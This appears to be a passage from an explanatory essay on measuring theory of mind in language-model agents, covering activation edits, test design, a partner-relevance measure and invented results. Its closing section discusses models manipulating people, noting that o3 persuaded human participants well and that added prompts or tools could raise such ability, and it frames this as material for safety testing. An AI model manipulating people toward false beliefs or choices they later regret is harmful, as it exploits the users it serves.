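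These weak effects fit the third explanation, but the researchers may have changed activations that the model wasn't using. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, illustrate the problem with a model navigating a maze alone. They pushed its activations towards a particular action at a point where a decoder could tell how close the model was to a decision. This produced the intended action 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. When they instead added a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second choice was correct, the model changed its choice every time it was less than 70% sure of its eventual action, and 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95% sure.

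A failed edit is therefore weak evidence unless researchers know the edit works on something. They could check whether it changes the model's answer to a question about the same belief. If the answer changes and the move doesn't, the third explanation is much more convincing. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) show how well an edit can work in a simple case. They trained small networks to predict the behaviour of two simple programs that reacted to each other. When they replaced a network's estimate of one program's hidden state, the network's predictions shifted about 98% of the way to what they should have been. But the networks never had to choose a move.

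Sobotka and colleagues also calculated that the models would have earned more in about 95% of the simple games if they had made the best response to the strategy that the decoder read from their activations. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. This is good evidence that the models failed to use information they had, but weaker evidence that they had formed a belief and ignored it. A decoder given only the record of the game estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well, and making that estimate is close to tallying past moves.

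These edits concerned the opponent's strategy or cards, not the opponent's beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has yet edited represented beliefs during a game that requires theory of mind. It suggests trying this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Outside researchers can run such experiments only on models whose internals they can access, which usually excludes the most capable ones.

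### Deciding whether to think about minds

Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that theory of mind involves first deciding whether and how deeply to think about other minds, and then reasoning correctly at that depth. If Sally has gone home, you can fetch the marble without thinking about her. If she is searching for it, you need to consider where she will go. If she is watching you for clues, you also need to consider what she thinks you know, and you might walk to an empty box to mislead her.

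A player can fail by ignoring other minds when they matter, by thinking about them when there is no need, or by reasoning badly at the right depth. Thinking more deeply takes time and effort and isn't always better. Wagner and colleagues note that a player who reasons too shallowly may miss a rival's bad intentions, while one who looks for hidden motives in a cooperative partner may see motives that aren't there.

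Most tests for language models leave out the first step, which is deciding whose mind to consider and how many levels of belief to track. A question such as "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" already specifies both. Wagner and colleagues asked models how many levels each question in two difficult benchmarks required. GPT-4o was almost always right, which suggests that the benchmarks are difficult because of the reasoning. This result doesn't show that GPT-4o would choose the right depth in a game without such questions.

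If Wagner and colleagues are right, a reminder supplies part of the ability that the test is meant to measure. The main result should therefore be the score without reminders, and the score with them should be used only to diagnose failures. The test should also include contests in which Sally's belief doesn't matter, so that a model loses points if it waits for a rival who has gone home.

### Building the test

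Researchers should ask the belief question and score the move in the same situation. Averages from separate sets of items can mislead because one set may be easier. Averages from the same items can also hide how often the model gets both right. If it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and makes the correct move on 50 of those 100 items, it could be right on both in anywhere from 30 to 50 items. Researchers should therefore report how often the model moved correctly on the items it answered correctly.

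Asking participants about the other player may remind them to consider that player when they move. With people, researchers can only vary whether the question comes before or after the move. With a language model, they can copy the game at the moment of choice, ask the question in one copy and have the model move in the other. The question should come at that moment because a model's answer can change as it reasons. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, a model often misidentified a partner who copied its previous move. In 94.6% of the rounds where it made this mistake, it had given the right answer earlier in its reasoning. Some of these earlier answers were probably guesses, since the researchers repeated the question after every sentence and offered only five options.

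The items should also vary so that no familiar clue gives the answer. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* describes a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might answer "kitchen" only because forks are usually there. Half the stories should therefore start with the fork in the bedroom.

A full-information version of each item gives players everything they would otherwise have to infer. If players fail this version too, the item is too hard for other reasons, and their failure on the original is not evidence about theory of mind.

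The partner should respond only to actions that suit its beliefs and desires. The bot in MindGames, which could be persuaded only with facts, meets this condition. In the marble contest, hurrying should win half the time and waiting the other half, so that a player who always does either one scores 50%. Researchers should calculate the expected scores for simple tactics like these as well as for guessing. They can lower those scores by pairing two versions of each contest, one in which Sally saw the move and one in which she didn't, and giving credit only for winning both. Guessing will then score 25%, and always hurrying will score zero.

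Repeated runs show whether a success was luck. A model with a 70% chance of winning a contest will win all three of three runs only 34% of the time. Researchers can reasonably report either the average success rate or the share of contests won in every run, but they must use the same measure for questions and moves. The headline comparison in EnactToM did not. The model must also stay the same between runs. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* warns that a company may train a closed model on test items the model has failed, which raises its score without changing how it reasons.

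Finally, people should play under the same rules, with the same record of past rounds and the same number of attempts, since adults don't always act on their own forecasts either.

### Checking that the partner matters

Riemer and colleagues propose a measure of whether a game requires players to adapt to their partners at all. Draw two partners at random from those used in the test. Work out the best way to play against the first, then play that way against the second and record the regret. The measure is the average regret per round over all such draws:

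relevance = E[regret(best play against partner 1, used against partner 2)] / T

Here E means the average and T is the number of rounds. Rock, Paper, Scissors scores 1 when each partner always repeats one move. The Prisoner's Dilemma scores 0 with such partners, because defecting is best whether the partner always cooperates or always defects. Riemer and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma with these partners in some of their experiments, so the models' regret in those games shows that they played badly, but not that they failed to adapt to a partner.

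Adding a partner who plays tit-for-tat changes this. Suppose that both players earn 3 points a round if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and that a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. In a long game, it is best to cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner and to defect against the other two. The regret per round, ignoring the first round, is as follows:

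| Player prepared for | Meets a partner who always cooperates | Meets one who always defects | Meets one who plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the three partners are equally common, the relevance is 7/9, or about 0.78 points a round. Doubling every payoff would double this figure, so it can't be compared directly with the one for Rock, Paper, Scissors. High relevance also doesn't mean that players must think about minds, since a program that repeats whatever has earned the most can adapt too. The measure is most useful for rejecting games in which the partner makes no difference.

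### Reading the results

The table shows invented results for four models that each play 200 marble contests. Guessing would score about 50% on both the belief question and the move, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The last column shows how well each model played when the researchers told it where its rival would go.

| Model | Belief question | Right move | Right move when told where the rival will go |
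|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| B | 95% | 53% | 96% |
| C | 55% | 93% | 95% |
| D | 52% | 49% | 94% |

Model A can tell what its rival knows and play accordingly in contests like these, but it might be following the rule that a rival who was in the room when the marble was moved knows where it is. The researchers could test this with a rival who was in the room but asleep, or one who was out but heard about the move from a friend.

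Model B plays well when given the rival's destination, so it understands the contest. But it may still mispredict what the rival will do, as many models did in SimpleToM. If B predicts correctly when asked, the researchers can next try a reminder, then an edit to its activations.

Model C wins but fails questions about what its rival knows. Always hurrying or always waiting would win only half the contests, so it must be responding to something that differs between them. It may have a rule that works, or it may use information about the rival that it cannot report. A badly worded question could also produce this pattern. In a less balanced game, C might just have a good default move. For example, the model in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* correctly identified a randomly moving partner only 26% of the time, but gave the best move an average probability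 of 87%. It tended to defect when it was unsure, and defecting was the best reply to that partner.

Model D can play the contest but fails to predict what its rival will do, which is the clearest evidence of a missing ability. A reminder is still worth trying before drawing that conclusion, because D may have the ability but not have used it, even when answering the question. If D had also scored about 50% in the last column, its results wouldn't be evidence about its theory of mind, because it might not have understood how to win.

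### Costs and simpler alternatives

Even with these controls, a participant's score reflects planning, memory and language as well as theory of mind, and it may also reflect a sense of direction. In one of Yan and colleagues' trials, a model's stated belief did not match where it finally moved, apparently because it misjudged directions from its own position. Full-information versions of a task help to show how much these other abilities affect the score, but they also make the planning easier, as in EnactToM.

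Tests with simulated partners may not predict how well a model does with people, but hiring people costs far more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 50% and 60%, researchers need about 390 games for each model. If each game took one person ten minutes, comparing two models would take 130 hours of paid time. A sensible compromise is to use programmed partners to learn why a model fails, and then run a smaller study with people to see whether the same failures occur.

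Sometimes an observer test is the right choice. Riemer and colleagues accept that predicting others can be enough when a model only provides insights and people decide what to do. If a negotiator wants to know what the other side believes, the obvious test is to check whether the model's answers are correct. If she also wants advice on what to offer, researchers should test the advice too. Even a model that only observes the other side participates in a conversation with the negotiator. It may understand her opponent perfectly and still explain the opponent's position in a way she misunderstands.

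An observer test should also give more weight to errors that would change a decision. If Sally is more likely to go to the basket than the box, you should wait. Mistaking a 60% chance that she goes to the basket for a 90% chance wouldn't change that decision, but mistaking 52% for 48% would lead you to hurry, even though the error is smaller.

### Low scores and manipulation

A model that does badly on tests of theory of mind may still be good at manipulating people. In the persuasion experiments, o3 rarely persuaded the bot in hidden games but did well with people, who may give in when they hear many claims.

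A low score may also depend on how researchers ran the test, since o1-preview did much better when it chose its moves from a menu. Someone who wanted to manipulate people could add a similar menu, or a separate program that reminds the model to find out what its target wants. A safety test should therefore include the best prompts and tools that a determined user could add, even though the main score for theory of mind should come from unprompted play.

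The most direct test of manipulation measures whether people who interact with a model come to believe something false or make choices they later regret. Riemer and colleagues support safeguards where a model's interests conflict with a user's, and argue that measuring functional theory of mind would help show how far models can exploit people. But a model that scores badly on this measure may still be able to exploit people in other ways.
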